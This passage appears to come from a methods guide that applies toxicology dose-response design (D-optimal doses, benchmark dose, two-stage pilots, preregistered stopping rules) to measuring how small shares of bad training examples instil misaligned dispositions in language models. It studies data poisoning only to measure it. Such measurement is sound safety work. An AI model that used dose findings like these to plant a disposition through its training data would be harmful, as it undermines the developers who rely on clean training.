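Optimal design theory turns this reasoning into a calculation, which Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2014), in *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints*, explain for toxicologists. For each run, let f be the column of four numbers that give the response's sensitivity to each parameter at that dose. The information matrix adds up one term for each run:

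J = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + …

The larger J is, the smaller the errors in the estimated parameters. No design is best for all four parameters at once, so a common compromise is D-optimality, which chooses the doses and the number of runs at each dose to maximize the determinant of J. This minimizes the volume of the region of plausible parameter values, which is proportional to 1/√det(J). With exactly four dose levels, the determinant is proportional to the product of the numbers of runs at the four levels, which is largest when each level gets a quarter of the runs.

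### The four-dose optimum and its weakness

In the 2014 paper, a computer algorithm started with equal weights on 101 possible doses and kept shifting weight towards the most informative ones. For the log-logistic curve, nearly all the weight ended up on four doses: the lowest, the highest and two in between. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, put the two middle doses at

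ED50 × e^(−1.04/n) and ED50 × e^(1.04/n)

where the curve has completed 26% and 74% of its rise. For the curve in the table, these are the 18% and 50% shares.

The formula contains the ED50 and the steepness, which the experiment is supposed to find, so the developer has to guess both before choosing the doses. If n were 1 instead of 2, the best middle doses would be 11% and 85%.

A moderately wrong guess reduces the design's efficiency only a little. If the true ED50 is twice the guess, the design needs 109 observations to match 100 from a design based on the right value. If the steepness is also twice the guess, it needs 164, because most of the rise then falls between the two middle doses. For a similar curve based on the normal distribution, the same two errors raise the number to 385, while spreading the observations evenly over all 101 doses would take only 148. For the log-logistic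 curve, the 2026 paper gives a worse case, in which the true ED50 is 6.4 times the guess and the steepness is 1.6 times the guess. The four-dose design's efficiency then falls below 30%, so it needs more than three times as many observations as the best design.

### A design that tolerates wrong guesses

To find a design that works better when the guess is wrong, Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider calculated each design's efficiency for 10,201 combinations of true ED50 and steepness. The true ED50 was up to 20 times higher or lower than the guess, and the true steepness up to 4.5 times. The four-dose optimum had an average efficiency of 47%.

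Their recommended design has ten doses and an average efficiency of 73%. It puts 19.6% of the observations at zero dose, 19.6% at the highest feasible dose, and 7.6% at each of eight doses in between. Those eight are centred on the guessed ED50, and each is about 2.7 times the one before (one natural-log step). (The paper's abstract gives 4.7% for the eight doses, but only the 7.6% in its table brings the total to 100%.) If the guess is exactly right, the ten-dose design needs only about 15% more observations than the optimum, and it protects against a wrong guess.

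Both papers assume that measurements are equally noisy at every dose. Response rates usually vary less from run to run when they are close to 0%, so the best middle doses for training experiments would be somewhat different.

The best design also depends on what the developer wants to know. In *A model-based approach to designing developmental toxicology experiments using sea urchin embryos*, Collins, Cui and colleagues (2022) recommend settling the goal, the curve and the dose range before choosing any doses. A developer interested only in the benchmark dose could choose the doses that minimise the error in estimating it. But such designs often use very few dose levels, and then the results can't show whether the assumed curve was wrong.

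### Different doses for a threshold

The hockey-stick model has three parameters, so it needs at least three levels. Below the breakpoint the response depends only on the background. Above it, the response also depends on the slope and the breakpoint. Suppose one level is zero, one is 100%, and the third is a share x above the breakpoint. Then

det(J) is proportional to (1 − x)²

and the best choice for x is just above the breakpoint. The smooth curve needed two doses on its slope, whereas this model needs one dose right where the rise begins.

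A wrong guess can also reduce efficiency much more here. If the breakpoint is at 20% and the developer puts the middle dose at 40%, the design is still 83% efficient. If the middle dose is at 19%, the efficiency is zero, because only one dose is then on the rising part, and many combinations of slope and breakpoint fit a single point. The developer should therefore err on the high side when choosing the middle dose, and add another dose on the rising part to check that it is straight. Three levels are also too few for the breakpoint tests described earlier, which need runs at doses where the hockey stick and the smooth alternatives predict different results.

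### Many small groups or a few large ones

A traditional toxicology study has a control group and three dose groups. In *Few large, or many small dose groups?*, Slob and Pieters (1997) used computer simulations to show that spreading the same number of animals over more doses makes an accurate estimate more likely. Slob, Moerbeek and colleagues (2005) reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of simulations in *A Statistical Evaluation of Toxicity Study Designs*. The main advantage of using many doses is that it reduces the risk of placing them badly by chance. Slob, Moerbeek and colleagues suggest six dose groups as a compromise when individual measurements vary a lot.

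Real studies show the same pattern. Wignall and colleagues found that the data sets to which they could fit an acceptable curve tended to have more dose groups and fewer animals in each. This may be partly because a test of fit is less likely to reject a wrong curve when the groups are small. They warn that a study still needs enough animals to detect a response. The UK's Committee on Toxicity now recommends studies with multiple dose levels instead of large numbers of animals in a few groups.

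In training experiments, a run is the equivalent of an animal, so this evidence favours one run at each of many doses. A fitted curve combines information from neighbouring doses, so a run at 16% partly serves as a replicate of one at 20%. But one run per dose can't show how much runs vary at a given dose, or whether they split into two groups, so the developer also needs some replicates.

### Three distinguishable responses

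More and colleagues describe a check for whether data can support a benchmark dose. The assessor compares every pair of dose groups with a one-sided test and counts the clearly different levels of response. Three levels are usually enough, because they show the background, the high end and something in between.

If the results fall into only two levels and only the controls are at the lower one, the whole rise occurs below the lowest dose tested, and the interval for the benchmark dose will be very wide. If instead the results at 20% and 50% match the controls and only the result at 100% is higher, the data may still be usable, because several doses show where the effect is small.

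The test needs a measure of spread within each dose group, and here that means differences between runs, not between answers.

### Fitting the doses to a training set

The share of targeted data can't exceed 100%, but the ten-dose design can require higher doses. With a guessed ED50 of 30%, its eight middle doses would run from 0.9% to 993%, and three of them would be impossible. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider warn that their ready-made designs perform poorly when the highest feasible dose lies inside the range of the other doses.

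The developer could instead start at 100% and go down in natural-log steps:

| Share | 100% | 37% | 14% | 5% | 1.8% | 0.67% | 0.25% | 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples in 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,207 | 812 | 299 | 110 | 40 | 15 | 5 or 6 |

This series is centred on a share of 3%, so it suits a disposition that very little data can instil. For a disposition with an ED50 near 30%, the last three or four runs would look like controls. At the lowest dose, the result could also depend heavily on which five or six examples the developer picked. Doubling the share each time covers a narrower range but puts more runs where the curve is likely to rise.

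The curve may not reach its plateau even at 100% bad data. With an ED50 of 80% and n = 2, a model trained only on bad data would show 61% of the maximum rise. This affects the benchmark dose much less than the estimates of M and the ED50, because the benchmark dose depends mostly on the lower part of the curve. More and colleagues allow assessors to supply a prior for an unseen maximum, but caution that this adds its own uncertainty. The developer could also report the benchmark dose without giving a value for the maximum.

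The zero-dose models should be trained on clean data for the same number of steps as the others. The developer has to arrange this unless the total amount of data is fixed. Zero dose should also get more runs than any single middle dose, because an error in the background estimate shifts every comparison. The ten-dose design gives zero dose 2.6 times as many observations as each middle dose.

The 120 reckless answers in the developer's set are enough for doses up to 2%, but higher doses need more answers of the same kind. If the extra answers are more blatant or follow a different template, the upper part of the curve will describe a different kind of data from the lower part.

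### A plan for 24 runs

The ten-dose design needs 28 runs, after rounding, to have at least two observations at every dose, which is already too many. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider suggest a pilot stage when the developer has little idea of the ED50, and 24 runs are enough for a pilot and a follow-up.

In the first stage, the developer trains four controls and one model at each of eight shares. Doubling from 1% up to 64% and adding 100% covers most of the range and includes the 2% share that the developer actually has. Suppose the results look like this (the figures are invented):

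| Share | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answers | 0.8% to 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% | 38.0% |

The controls average about 1%, so a benchmark response of 10% extra risk means a rate of about 11%. A straight line between the results at shares of 16% and 32% reaches that rate at a share of about 20%. If results near this share vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the 90% interval for the share is about 16% to 23%.

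The second stage consists of three runs with different seeds at each of three doses around the estimate, for example 13%, 20% and 30%, plus three more controls. If the curve is roughly straight over that range, the nine runs narrow the interval to about 3 points. Repeating the first stage would narrow it only to about 5 points, because most of the extra runs would be far from the benchmark dose.

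Spreading the nine runs over three doses, instead of putting them all at 20%, gives an estimate of the local slope and some protection if the first estimate was off. It also allows the check for distinguishable responses, using seven controls, three runs at 13% and three at 30%. The seeds should determine which bad examples each run gets as well as their order, because otherwise the replicates would all share the peculiarities of one selection.

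The three extra controls guard against changes between the stages, such as an update to the judge or the training software. Biologists have the same problem when an experiment spans several plates of cell cultures, and Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider advise dividing each plate's results by the average of its controls. Dividing by a background near 1% would magnify small errors, so the developer should first compare the two sets of controls and, if they differ, fit a separate background for each stage.

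Other first-stage results call for a different second stage:

- If even the 1% share has nearly the full effect, the remaining doses should go below 1%.
- If no dose differs from the controls, there is no benchmark dose to refine. More runs at 100% and at the share of practical interest would lower the limit on what the experiment could have missed.
- If neighbouring doses give wildly different results, such as 2% and then 60% and then 5%, runs may be splitting into two groups. Nine runs at a single dose would show this better than three at each of three doses.
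- If the response falls at high shares, the developer needs runs near both doses where the curve crosses the benchmark response. The standard designs don't suit such curves.

A developer with suitable software could choose the second-stage runs one at a time. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size and amount of training data. After each result, the method refits the law, keeps several plausible versions of it, and picks the run expected to give the largest reduction in uncertainty per unit of budget, counting only uncertainty in the region the researcher wants to predict. On most of the eight groups of tasks, it needed only about 10% of the full budget to predict as well as a fit to all the data.

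D-optimal choices did better than random ones on six of the eight tasks at the largest budget tested, and the method aimed at the target region did at least as well as D-optimality on all eight. This supports concentrating the second stage around the benchmark dose. Their method starts with 2.5 runs per parameter, or ten for a four-parameter curve, which is close to the 12 runs in the first stage here. They warn that it may be unreliable if there is an abrupt change that neither the early runs nor the assumed formula captures. A researcher looking for thresholds should therefore keep a few runs for doses that look uninteresting under the current fit.

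### Another run or more answers

The design effect limits how much a developer can learn by collecting more answers from the same models. Let p be the average response rate and s the standard deviation of the true rates of different runs. With R runs and m answers from each, the variance of the average is

s²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rm)

Extra runs shrink both terms, but extra answers per run shrink only the second. If p is 10% and s is 3 percentage points, the two terms are equal at about 100 answers per run. Going far beyond that number hardly helps.

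Costs decide the rest. For a fixed budget, the best number of answers per run is about

m = √((cost of a run / cost of an answer) × p(1 − p)/s²)

If a run costs as much as 10,000 judged answers, this gives 1,000 answers per run in the example. For a large model, where a run may cost as much as a million judged answers, it gives 10,000 answers per run.

The calculation changes when the behaviour is rare. If p is 0.1% and s is 0.03 points, a run of 1,000 answers contains one bad answer on average, and sampling answers contributes 11 times as much variance as differences between runs. Collecting ten times as many answers per run would then cut the total variance by more than 80%, about as much as using nearly six times as many runs. So the controls and the lowest doses may need many more answers per run than the high doses.

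### What to fix before the first run

Before seeing the results, the developer should write down the benchmark response, the test prompts (both ordinary ones and ones with cues from the targeted data), the judge, and the judge's cut-off for a bad answer. Each of these choices can change the benchmark dose considerably, and a developer who made them afterwards could easily pick the most convenient combination.

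The plan should also specify any priors and the curves to be averaged, including at least one with a free maximum. More and colleagues say that assessors should decide before the analysis whether to use earlier evidence, not after comparing the results with and without it. The plan should define what counts as a failed run. A run that crashed can be repeated, but a run with a surprising result has to stay in the analysis.

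A developer can choose the second-stage doses from the first-stage results if the plan states the rule for choosing them. The stopping rule matters more. A developer might plan to stop after 24 runs whatever the result, or after 12 if no dose reaches the benchmark response. Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant is a bad rule, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

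The plan should also state when the result is too weak to use. More and colleagues advise caution if the benchmark dose is more than 20 times its lower limit, or less than a tenth of the lowest non-zero dose tested. They took these figures from US practice and describe them as indicators with no theoretical basis. A training experiment with exact doses should usually be able to meet a stricter standard.

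### With only four runs

A four-parameter curve can fit the results of four runs at four doses exactly, however noisy they are. That makes the fit nearly worthless, because no data are left over to estimate the error.

With few runs, it is better to ask a narrower question. A developer who wants to know whether a 2% share is tolerable could train two controls and two models at a 20% share. Suppose that in earlier experiments the standard deviation between runs was 3 points for models at 20% and 0.5 points for controls. If the two pairs have the same average, a rise of more than about 3.5 points at 20% is unlikely. If the effect is proportional to the share, the limit at 2% is 0.35 points, and if the curve rises late, the limit is lower still. But if the curve rises quickly and then levels off, the effect at 2% could be almost as large as at 20%, so the result is reassuring only if the developer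 has some reason to rule that shape out.

If the models at 20% are clearly worse than the controls, the four runs show that the bad answers can do harm at a realistic dose. They don't settle the question, but cleaning the data may well be cheaper than running a larger experiment.

One training run can sometimes cover several points on a dose-response curve. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten experiments while pretraining a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. Together the experiments changed only 1.8% of the training data. In one experiment, the training data repeated the answers to some test questions more often than the answers to others. The model's advantage was about 1 percentage point on questions whose answers appeared four times and 19 points on those whose answers appeared 144 times.

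A single training run could test several doses of a narrow habit, such as answering in a particular language after a particular name. A developer could give each of eight names a different dose, then swap the doses between names in the next run so that a name that happens to be easy to learn doesn't distort the curve. This would not work for broad misalignment, because all the bad examples would strengthen the same disposition and their doses would add up.

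Bordt and Pawelczyk also describe a way to check for such interference before starting the full run. They take a partly trained model, continue training it briefly on the data for one experiment at a time, and measure the outcomes of all the others. They detected no interference among their own ten experiments. When they did the same with standard benchmarks, training on the answers to an easy science test raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 points. Even without interference, the doses in a shared run have the same seed and general training, so measuring how much the curve varies still requires several such runs.
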